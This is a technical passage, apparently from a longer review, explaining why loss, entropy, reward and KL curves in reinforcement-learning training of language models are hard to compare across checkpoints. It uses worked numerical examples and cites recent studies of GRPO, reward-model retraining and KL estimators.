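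Grouping tokens, for instance by averaging the loss on every equals sign, does not rebuild the rows, because the average can change when only the mix of contexts changes. Suppose that the loss on an equals sign is 0.1 in routine arithmetic and 2.0 in unfamiliar algebra, and that neither number changes during training. At an early checkpoint, half of the policy's equals signs come from each setting, so the average is 1.05. Later the policy writes out more small steps, and 90% of its equals signs come from routine arithmetic. The average falls to 0.29, which looks like learning, although the model predicts equals signs exactly as well as before in each setting.

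Grouping by position has the same problem. The 200th token may fall in the middle of a calculation at one checkpoint and in the final answer at another, because responses get longer or shorter. This change can be so abrupt that tokens at the same position have little in common after a few hundred steps. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its responses had begun to reach the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%.

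Even grouping by outcome leaves a mixture. Yu and colleagues split the entropy over whole responses exactly, using $R=1$ for a response that the checker accepts, $R=0$ for one that it rejects, and $p_+$ for the probability of acceptance:

$$H(Y \mid x) = H(R \mid x) + p_+ H(Y \mid R=1, x) + (1-p_+) H(Y \mid R=0, x).$$

The first term is the two-action example with success and failure as the actions. It falls from 0.693 to 0.325 whether the success rate goes from 50% to 90% or from 50% to 10%. The other two terms can fall because the policy makes fewer kinds of mistakes, has stopped using some correct methods, or words its responses more uniformly.

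### Entropy collapse in practice

Recent experiments show how large these changes are in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker supplies the score. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, covered eleven open models and three training algorithms, with no KL penalty. Entropy fell steeply at the start and then kept sliding towards zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. After 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the run, it had dropped by 73%, and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The relation between performance $R$ and entropy $H$ fitted the curve

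$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ for each setting. On this curve, performance reaches its ceiling of $b-a$ when the entropy runs out.

Cui and colleagues fitted that relation to runs in which nobody intervened to keep entropy up, and it did not hold under their own interventions, so one cannot rely on it to convert on-policy loss into accuracy and track progress that way. One of the interventions, KL-Cov, penalises the updates that reduce entropy most. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page of the open-source training library verl, a run with KL-Cov kept more than ten times the entropy at which the baseline levelled off. For Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks was 52.2% with KL-Cov and 45.8% without it.

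In the clearest comparison on a single model, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and varied the details of the update. One variant raised the upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens in successful responses gain probability faster.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Entropy | Average accuracy, five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.366 | 20.4% |
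| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| GRPO, four updates, higher clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% |

The trained models' entropies differ by a factor of 30, but their accuracies differ by one percentage point. In the last row, entropy ended higher than it began, so on-policy loss would have risen while accuracy more than doubled. The entropies come from the end of training and the accuracies from the checkpoint that did best on one benchmark, but that difference in timing can hardly explain a mismatch this large.

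Yu and colleagues found much the same in November 2026 with six training objectives on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the resulting models scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500, up from 48.6% and 36.0%. The 3B model with the best average accuracy had one of the lowest entropies, but no ranking by entropy matched the ranking by accuracy. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences between objectives mean little.

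Entropy and accuracy can also fall together. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) followed a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had received 5.8 epochs of supervised training before GRPO. Between steps 50 and 200, its worst-token entropy fell from 0.013 to 0.005, and the share of problems it solved on the first attempt fell from 8.5% to 2.0%.

Some methods use the policy's certainty as the reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) catalogues several, including one whose reward is the average log-probability of the model's own response. This reward is the on-policy loss per token with the sign reversed, so training directly pushes that loss down. In the paper's experiments, performance rose at first and then fell with every certainty-based or voting-based reward used, so a falling on-policy loss is not reliable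 evidence of learning. He, Zuo and colleagues explain that such rewards sharpen the preferences a model already has, which helps when its preferred answer is usually right but entrenches the mistake when that answer is wrong.

The early rise is real and is the best argument for taking the curve seriously, but the same reward can raise or lower accuracy, and a fall in on-policy loss could accompany either. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) introduced RENT, which rewards low entropy and uses no correct answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later tested RENT on five models and six benchmarks. RENT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 6.1% to 16.7% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, but lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 5.2% on a set of university-level mathematics questions. Of the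 30 runs, 11 collapsed before the last checkpoint.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B received a reward whenever its answer matched the majority of its own answers. By step 846, it gave the final answer 0 to both a chemistry problem about a sugar solution and a physics problem about a wheel, although its reasoning had reached the correct result each time. Every response agreed, so the reward was 1.0. A policy that always writes the same final answer also has almost no loss on that answer, even when the answer is wrong.

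Per-response measurements support the same conclusion. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability of correct and incorrect responses before and after GRPO. Both averages rose, and the gap between them shrank. The trained model was right more often, but its loss on a response had become a less reliable indicator of whether that response was correct.

### Sampling noise and data schedules

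Ordinary training curves are also noisy because each step uses a small random batch, as in the flat reward curve from Yao and colleagues. Taking more samples reduces this noise but does not remove the effect of on-policy sampling. In the two-action example, an estimate from fresh samples of the second policy has a standard error of about 0.02 with 1,024 samples and about 0.0007 with a million. Both estimates centre on 0.325, so the drop from 0.693 remains.

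Developers may also change pretraining data on purpose, for example by adding more code or mathematics late in a run. The training loss will then jump for reasons unrelated to learning, because it is no longer measured on the same distribution. This is easy to fix because the developer wrote the data schedule in advance. Two runs with different random seeds can receive the same text at step 10,000, and any checkpoint can process text from any stage.

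In reinforcement learning, the data at step 101 depend on the parameters after step 100, so no such schedule exists, and two runs that differ slightly at the start soon train on different responses. Pooling the rollouts of a whole run doesn't produce a neutral dataset either. Elliott and colleagues point out that a plain average of regret (the shortfall from the best achievable return) over such a pool estimates the average regret of the policies that generated the rollouts. This generally differs from the regret of the current policy or of any other single checkpoint.

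### Are the changes too small to matter?

Reinforcement learning usually proceeds in small steps, and most algorithms deliberately limit each update. One could therefore object that neighbouring checkpoints sample responses from nearly the same distribution, so the shift is negligible.

Between neighbours this is often fair. Yu and colleagues tested a first-order formula for how the entropy $h$ after a given prefix responds to a change $\Delta z$ in the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

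$$\Delta h \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\ln \pi(v),\, \Delta z(v)\big).$$

The formula predicted the direction of the change correctly for 42 of 44 pairs of adjacent checkpoints, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. In the two-action example, it works well for a small step. When the probability of A goes from 0.70 to 0.71, the formula predicts a change of −0.0086, and the true change is −0.0087. But when applied once to the whole move from 0.5 to 0.9, it predicts no change because the two log-probabilities are equal at the start, while the true change is −0.368.

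Small changes also compound. An update that lowers a token's log-probability by 0.01 makes the token about 1% less likely, but 300 such updates make it 20 times less likely. Changes also add up across a long response within a single update. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes almost 150 times more likely. In practice, most tokens may hardly change in probability, but a few large shifts early in a response are enough to change what follows. This fits the *DeepSeekMath* comparison, where training on stale answers fell behind training on fresh ones only later in the run.

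Comparing each checkpoint with the next on a shared batch and adding up the changes does not solve the problem either. Suppose the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in 40 equal steps, and at each step we score both neighbouring checkpoints on data from the older one. The mean loss rises slightly each time, and the 40 rises add up to about 0.011. With 400 steps, they add up to about 0.001. Comparing the first and last policies directly on the first policy's data gives a rise of 0.511. The total depends on the number of checkpoints because the batch changes with each comparison. For a fixed token in a fixed context, the changes add up to the difference between the first and last policies, so the loss on A falls by 0.588 however many checkpoints there are.

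## Rewards and advantages that change during training

Reinforcement learning minimises a loss that weights each token's log-probability by an advantage, which depends on the reward and on the other responses to the same prompt. The reward and the other responses can change during a run, so a plot of this training loss can compare checkpoints using different functions, even if the response stays the same.

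### Fixed, frozen and retrained rewards

The simplest source of reward is a fixed automatic checker. In *Euston* (2026), for instance, a response received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the label and 0 otherwise. Scoring used no other model, so the reward function did not change during training.

A frozen reward model also stays the same function throughout training, but the responses it scores change. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, explain that developers fit the reward model to responses from the starting policy, but training then moves the policy away, so the reward model has to score responses unlike any in its training data. A checker can also receive unfamiliar responses, such as a correct answer in a notation its matching rule doesn't cover. Both the reward model and the checker give a given response the same score at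 every checkpoint, so any change in the average score comes from the prompts and responses.

A constant scoring error does little harm to comparisons over time because it cancels when we subtract one checkpoint's average from another's. In a favourable example, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four other models, froze it, and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for 100 steps. The gap between average reward and true accuracy stayed between −0.04 and −0.06, so the error could account for at most 0.02 of any change in the average. With a simpler judge, the gap ranged from −0.09 to −0.13, which raises that limit to 0.04.

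Retraining the reward model on new responses changes the reward function, so the same response can get different scores at different checkpoints. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* continues training the reward model on the policy's recent responses, mixed with 10% older data, and resets the reference model to the current policy. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reconsider the scoring rules every five steps while training models on writing and role-play. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), the scoring criteria change when rewards stop distinguishing between responses, so the criteria can change at different steps in two runs.

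A reward that comes from a language model behind an API may also change without the developer's knowledge, because the provider can update the model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a check for product monitoring that would also work in training. The model acting as judge regularly rescores a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Since the items never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. The method detected a switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs. It needs some tolerance because even an unchanged judge can give different verdicts on the same item. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that repeated runs of two unchanged Claude Sonnet versions flipped 5.16% and 3.57% of verdicts on one benchmark.

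### How the weight of a response moves under a fixed reward

Even with a fixed checker, the advantage of a given response changes as the policy improves. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a fraction $p$ of correct responses in the group, the average that GRPO subtracts is $p$, and the standard deviation it divides by is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. As Mroueh shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), the advantages of correct and incorrect responses are therefore

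$$A^+ = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

Suppose one of eight responses is correct at an early checkpoint and seven of eight are correct at a later one. The table also includes a token whose probability is 0.5 at both checkpoints, so its unweighted loss is 0.69 each time.

| | One in eight correct | Seven in eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a correct response | 2.65 | 0.38 |
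| Advantage of an incorrect response | −0.38 | −2.65 |
| Weighted loss on the token, in a correct response | 1.83 | 0.26 |
| Weighted loss on the token, in an incorrect response | −0.26 | −1.83 |

The token's weighted loss in the correct response falls by 86% entirely because of the other responses in the group, although the model gives the token the same probability as before. A curve of per-sample training loss mixes this effect with any real change in the token's probability.

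The correct and incorrect responses in a group, however, always carry equal total weight, according to *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026). Each total, divided by the group size, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.33 in both columns of the table and peaks at 0.5 when half the responses are correct. If all the responses are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update except through any KL penalty.

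A response's advantage can also vary by chance, even when the policy stays the same. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly half the time and the program samples eight responses. For any given correct response, there is a 23% chance that the group contains at most three correct responses, which makes its advantage 1.29 or more, and a 23% chance that the group contains at least six, which makes its advantage 0.58 or less.

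The loss in a GRPO log can be even less informative than this weighted log-probability. GRPO's formula uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. This ratio is 1 before the first update on a batch, so without the KL term the loss on each response is minus its advantage, whatever the response's probability. The gradient still depends on the model's probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so its policy loss on each response was always minus the advantage.

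Continuous rewards raise a related problem. Li and colleagues found that scores from fixed scorers fell within a narrower range later in training. Normalisation hides this change, since four responses with scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 get the same advantages as four with scores of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. It is therefore better to record the log-probability, the raw reward and the group's average and spread separately than to plot only their combination.

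### Why scores from two reward models cannot be subtracted

Preference labels usually compare two responses to the same prompt. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns the reward model's scores for them into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]}}.$$

The formula contains only the difference between the scores. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, adding the same constant to both leaves the probability unchanged, and the constant can be different for every prompt. The preference data therefore can't determine it. Here are invented scores for two fixed responses to one prompt:

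| Reward model | Score of A | Score of B | A minus B | Probability that A is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| New version | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| New version, shifted by −3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

Response A seems to gain 2.8 points under the new version, but it loses 0.2 after the shift. The last two rows fit the preference data equally well, so neither change in A's raw score is meaningful. A's lead over B falls from 1.0 to 0.5 in both rows.

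The pairwise loss does nothing to ensure that two versions of a reward model have similar constants for each prompt. They may still end up with similar ones if they have the same starting point, and a real network may be unable to fit a separate constant for every prompt. But evidence from a production system suggests that levels do vary between prompts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its reward models gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations. When the team selected the prompts with the lowest average scores to find the hard ones, they got four times too many romantic role-play prompts.

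Comparing responses across prompts would remove much of this freedom. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not restrict comparisons to a single prompt. If such comparisons link all the prompts, raw scores from two versions would still differ, but by the same constant for every prompt.

Several comparisons between versions survive any shift by prompt:

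- the difference between the scores of two fixed responses to one prompt
- which of the two has the higher score
- the group-normalised advantages within a stored group of responses

The difference in scores can still change because the new version gives larger margins everywhere. Wolf and colleagues handle scale by standardising each reward model's scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one before they compare versions. This removes a common scale and a common constant, but not constants that differ by prompt. Removing those requires subtracting within each prompt first. Every version should also be standardised on the same stored responses, because standardising each checkpoint on its own responses would set every average to zero and erase the trend.

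### Repeated retraining at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* documents in detail how Meta repeatedly retrained its models while developing 15 versions of a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between January 2024 and April 2025. After deploying a version, the team collected new conversations, asked annotators to compare responses, and trained new reward models on the enlarged dataset. The team then used these reward models to train the next version. The reward changed between versions, rather than every few steps as in *EvoRS*.

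Nie and colleagues report results for four reward models from late 2024. Each was trained on all the data up to its date, and their newest batches were 25 to 41 days apart. The table gives the percentage of pairs from existing conversations on which each reward model agreed with the annotators.

| Reward model | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
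| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

On the December pairs, agreement rises from 57.5% with the September model to 74.2% with the December model, so the two models must rank at least 16.7% of these pairs differently. A shift that depends only on the prompt would leave the rankings unchanged, so the reward function itself changed. On the September pairs, agreement differs by only 1.7 points. The two models may rank those pairs similarly, but they could also disagree on many of them and make a similar number of errors.

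When each reward model is measured only on its own month's pairs, the scores are 72.5, 72.1, 72.5 and 74.2. These similar scores can hide changes in the reward models because the pairs also differ from month to month, and they can become harder as the policy improves. In Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), annotators compared responses from ever newer models in 14 weekly batches and increasingly rated the two responses as nearly equal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that one preference model's accuracy was 74%, 70% and 67% on pairs from three successive stages of data collection.

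The annotators' standards can also drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on 18 models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average increase was 1.40 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend in votes on other unchanged models reduced the average increase to 0.19 points a month. Nie and colleagues kept their annotation guidelines nearly constant, which helps but doesn't guarantee constant judgements. Asking annotators to relabel some old pairs would reveal a shift.

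### Rescoring stored responses with one frozen version

A simple remedy is to store the responses of every checkpoint and score them all with one version of the reward model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* did this by using its final preference model to score responses from all three stages of its data. The scores rose from each stage to the next, and because the same model produced them all, the rise could not come from a change in the reward.

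The prompts must also be the same for every checkpoint, so that each prompt's constant contributes equally to every average and cancels in comparisons between checkpoints. If later checkpoints answer more prompts that have high constants, their average rises even if no response improves.

Rescoring a stored response always gives the same number, because neither the response nor the reward function changes. The method therefore restores a curve of average reward but not a curve for each sample. A per-sample curve has to track the response's log-probability, or its advantage over the responses that each checkpoint gives to the same prompt.

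The choice of version matters because training may no longer use the target that a given version represents. Wolf and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating human labellers with a fixed 7-billion-parameter model through four rounds of retraining. The same model scored the resulting policies, and it was the right standard in every round because it had produced all the preference labels. A real run with changing annotators and criteria has no single standard that is right for every round.

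Using the latest version of the reward doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues took the final reward system from an *EvoRS* run and used it from the start of a new run. The resulting model scored 60.6 on a role-play benchmark, while the model trained with the changing reward scored 65.7. The final reward was evidently no substitute for the sequence of rewards that led to it. A curve based on the final reward can also make early training look like a failure to meet criteria that did not yet exist.

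A new model can appear better than its predecessor under one reward model and worse under another. Nie and colleagues measured how often a new chat model's response outscored its predecessor's response to the same prompt. For version 12, the rate was 70.7% with the reward model trained on user traffic, but 43.7% with the one trained on internal traffic.

### Scoring every checkpoint with every reward version

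A more informative approach is to score each checkpoint's responses with each saved reward version. Suppose a run used an old reward model up to step 100 and a new one up to step 200. In this invented example, each entry is the average lead of a checkpoint's responses over a fixed reference response to the same prompt:

| | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 100 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Checkpoint 200 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

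If the run's log records only the reward in use, it contains 1.0 and 1.5, a rise of 0.5. The columns show that the policy got worse by 0.2 according to the old reward and better by 1.1 according to the new one. The rows show the effect of changing the reward: −0.6 for the responses of checkpoint 100 and +0.7 for those of checkpoint 200. (Comparing along a row assumes that the two versions have similar scales.)

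The logged rise of 0.5 is the sum of −0.2 and +0.7, or of −0.6 and +1.1, depending on whether we change the policy or the reward first. The same kind of ambiguity arose when we divided a change in on-policy loss between the model and the data. The grid measures this ambiguity but does not remove it. The order would not matter if the policy's improvement were the same in both columns.

For a single fixed response, most of the grid is unnecessary. Its log-probability depends only on the checkpoint, and its lead over a reference response depends only on the reward version. Its advantage depends on both:

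$$A_{t,v}(x,y) = \frac{r_v(x,y) - \operatorname{mean}_{y' \sim \pi_t} r_v(x,y')}{\operatorname{sd}_{y' \sim \pi_t} r_v(x,y')}.$$

Here $t$ is the checkpoint and $v$ is the reward version. An additive constant for each prompt cancels in the numerator, and a common scale factor cancels in the fraction. Changing $t$ alone shows how the response's weight changes because the policy's other responses change, and changing $v$ alone shows the effect of the new reward.

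Generating the responses usually takes the most compute, but each checkpoint has to do it only once. With 20 checkpoints, 500 prompts and eight responses per prompt, that makes 80,000 responses, and scoring each one with four reward versions makes 320,000 scores.

*Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018) provides a precedent from image generation. It used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. The discriminator also learns, so the generator's objective changes during training. The researchers matched 20 saved checkpoints of the generators and discriminators against one another, and the win rates tracked training progress about as well as a separate image classifier did. They also tried leaving out matches between distant checkpoints, which saves computation, and summarising the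 rest as a skill rating. However, a single rating per checkpoint cannot represent a policy that improves under one reward and gets worse under another.

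## The KL penalty and the reference model

Many training objectives combine the reward with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. The size of the penalty depends on the current policy, but whether the objective itself changes between checkpoints depends mainly on whether the reference model and the strength of the penalty stay fixed.

### The objective and its optimum

For one prompt $x$, the objective is

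$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, write both terms as a single sum over responses:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

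The last denominator does not sum to 1, but dividing it by its total $Z(x)$ turns it into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this back gives the form derived in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) and several other papers:

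$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The policy appears only in the first term, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimum, and maximising the objective means minimising the KL divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$. The exponential form is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution and that research on language models largely rediscovered it.

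Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The better response has a weight of $0.5\,e^{2} = 3.69$ and the worse one a weight of 0.5, so the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119.

| Probability of the better response | Expected reward | KL divergence from the reference | Objective |
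|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.082 | 0.659 |
| 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.717 |
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.495 | 0.703 |

Beyond 0.881 the expected reward still rises, but the penalty rises faster.

### Does the penalty give each checkpoint a different objective?

The target $\pi^*$ depends on the reward, $\beta$ and the reference model, but not on the current policy, so it stays the same throughout training if those three are fixed. For a fixed response, the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_t/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the response's loss under the reference model minus its loss at checkpoint $t$. Tracking this quantity adds no information to the ordinary loss curve, because it is the same curve negated and shifted by a constant.

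The penalty can also keep older samples useful by limiting how far the policy moves. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained models on stale responses and found that a correctly implemented penalty stabilised runs that were unstable without it. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that, in GRPO with sparse rewards, error grew during training without the penalty. That penalty tied the policy to the one that had generated the batch, not to a separate reference model.

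This protection depends on $\beta$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's probability for any response is within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference model's. That factor is 7.4 for $\beta = 0.5$ but $e^{1000}$ for $\beta = 0.001$, a common value in recent recipes. With a $\beta$ that small and rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on correct responses, as long as the reference model can produce them. Old samples of wrong answers would then carry little information about the policy that training is moving toward.

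The penalty does break comparability in the training signal itself. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, programs often estimate the penalty token by token as

$$\beta\,\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big].$$

If a program subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, the same response gets a different penalised reward at every checkpoint. In the example, as the policy approaches the optimum, the better response's penalised reward falls from 1 to 0.717 and the worse one's rises from 0 to 0.717. They meet because no response has an advantage over another at the optimum. A plot of penalised rewards would make the worse response appear to improve.

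Another problem is that the average KL divergence in a training log is taken over the policy's newest responses, so, like on-policy loss, it can change because the policy reaches different contexts.

Finally, the LLC and susceptibilities require a checkpoint to lie near a minimum of the loss used to measure it, and the penalty affects whether it does. The optimum in the example isn't a minimum of regret, which is still 0.119 there and would fall if the policy chose the better response more often. It isn't a minimum of next-token loss on a fixed dataset either, unless that dataset has the same distribution as the optimal policy. It is a minimum of the negative of the penalised objective.

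### A signal from pairs of responses

The formula for the optimum also yields a signal that stays comparable for individual samples. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \ln Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels when one response is compared with another. For two fixed responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, define

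$$D_t = \ln \frac{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

This paired signal is zero at the optimum. In the example, it starts at $0 - 0 - 2 = -2$, rises to −1.15 when the better response has probability 0.7, and reaches 0 when that probability is 0.881. At 0.95 the signal is +0.94, so the policy has gone past the optimum.

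In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse Rebel-OnPolicy, a training method built on the same cancellation. The method samples two responses to each prompt and minimises the squared difference between their rewards and their log-ratios, which is $D_t^2$ multiplied by $\beta^2$. They prove that only the target policy minimises the average of this squared difference. Comparing checkpoints requires a fixed set of pairs instead of pairs sampled from the newest policy.

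The change in $D_t$ between two checkpoints is the change in $\ln[\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)/\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)]$. The reward, $\beta$ and the reference model cancel, so they determine only where zero lies. A mistake in $\beta$ or a retrained reward model therefore shifts the curve up or down without changing its shape.

Pairs with equal rewards are especially useful because their target doesn't depend on $\beta$. If the reference model gives two correct solutions probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and a later checkpoint gives them 0.6 and 0.05, the signal has moved from 0 to 1.79. The policy now favours the first solution more than the reward and the penalty justify, and a plot of accuracy would not show this.

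A zero for one pair doesn't prove that the policy is optimal, because the policy could still give a third response far too much probability. The signal is also very sensitive for long responses, because small changes to each token add up. Raising the probability of each of 500 tokens by 1% in $y_1$ alone raises $D_t$ by about 5, more than twice the distance from start to optimum in the example.

A run may also move away from the optimum while its reward improves. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, the policy starts at the reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and $\beta$ is 0.1. One exact gradient step of size 1 on the three logits raises the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.56. But the second-best response gains more probability than the best one because the policy samples it more often. The paired signal for the two therefore moves from −2.0 to −2.1.

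Huang and colleagues prove that this can become severe. They construct a problem where the starting model needs at most six samples on average to produce a best response. REINFORCE can make those responses exponentially rare while the expected reward keeps rising, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. This happens even with exact gradients and a penalty of any strength towards the starting model. The construction is a worst case, not a measurement of a real run, but it shows that a policy's expected reward can rise without the policy approaching $\pi^*$.

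### KL estimates and other changes to the target

Computing the KL divergence over whole responses exactly would require a sum over all of them, so programs estimate it from the tokens they sample. With $\rho$ for the reference probability of a token divided by its current probability, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) defines three common estimators:

$$k_1 = -\ln \rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln \rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \ln \rho.$$

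Over samples from the current policy, $k_1$ and $k_3$ average to the true KL divergence, while $k_2$ generally does not. Unlike $k_1$, $k_3$ is never negative. Developers often prefer $k_3$ for its lower variance, although its variance may no longer be lower once the policy has moved far enough from the reference. The table compares two policies with a reference that gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5.

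| Policy | True KL divergence | Average of $k_2$ | Standard deviation of $k_1$ | Standard deviation of $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.0201 | 0.0199 | 0.199 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.659 | 0.674 |

A KL estimator that is correct on average can still produce the wrong gradient. Shah and colleagues distinguish between subtracting the estimate from the reward, where the program treats it as a constant, and adding it to the loss, where the program differentiates it. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, but adding it to the loss gives an average gradient of zero, by the expected grad-log-prob lemma. The penalty still appears in the logs, but its only effect on training is to add noise.

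Adding $k_3$ to the loss, as GRPO does, gives the gradient of the token-level divergence with the policy and the reference swapped. Training with this loss was stable in Shah and colleagues' experiments, but models trained with $k_1$ in the reward did better. For Qwen2.5-7B with $\beta = 0.05$, their average relative gain was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college science questions. Subtracting $k_3$ from the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ they tried.

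Newer methods correct the gradient in different ways. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies $k_3$ by the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sums the divergence exactly over the most likely tokens and estimates the rest from samples.

These choices affect the paired signal because they change the policy that training converges to. The next table shows the results of some of them in the two-response example, treating each response as a single token and using exact averages.

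| Training method, with $\beta = 0.5$ | Final probability of the better response | Final paired signal |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ subtracted from the reward | 0.881 | 0 |
| $k_3$ added to the loss | 0.809 | −0.56 |
| $k_3$ added to the loss, rewards divided by their standard deviation | 0.947 | +0.89 |
| Squared loss with the mean reward as baseline | 0.833 | −0.39 |
| $k_1$ added to the loss | approaches 1 | grows without limit |

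The fourth row resembles the method behind the Kimi models before any reset of the reference. That method fits log-ratios to rewards minus the average reward. Huang and colleagues show that using this average in place of the exact normaliser biases the policy towards the reference. A steady nonzero value may therefore reflect the training method rather than unfinished learning.

Length normalisation has a similar effect. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so a token in a correct 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a correct 100-token response. *BFS-PO* (2026) explains that this disadvantages long correct answers and reduces the penalty on long wrong ones. The reward difference in $D_t$ therefore no longer matches what the run optimises.

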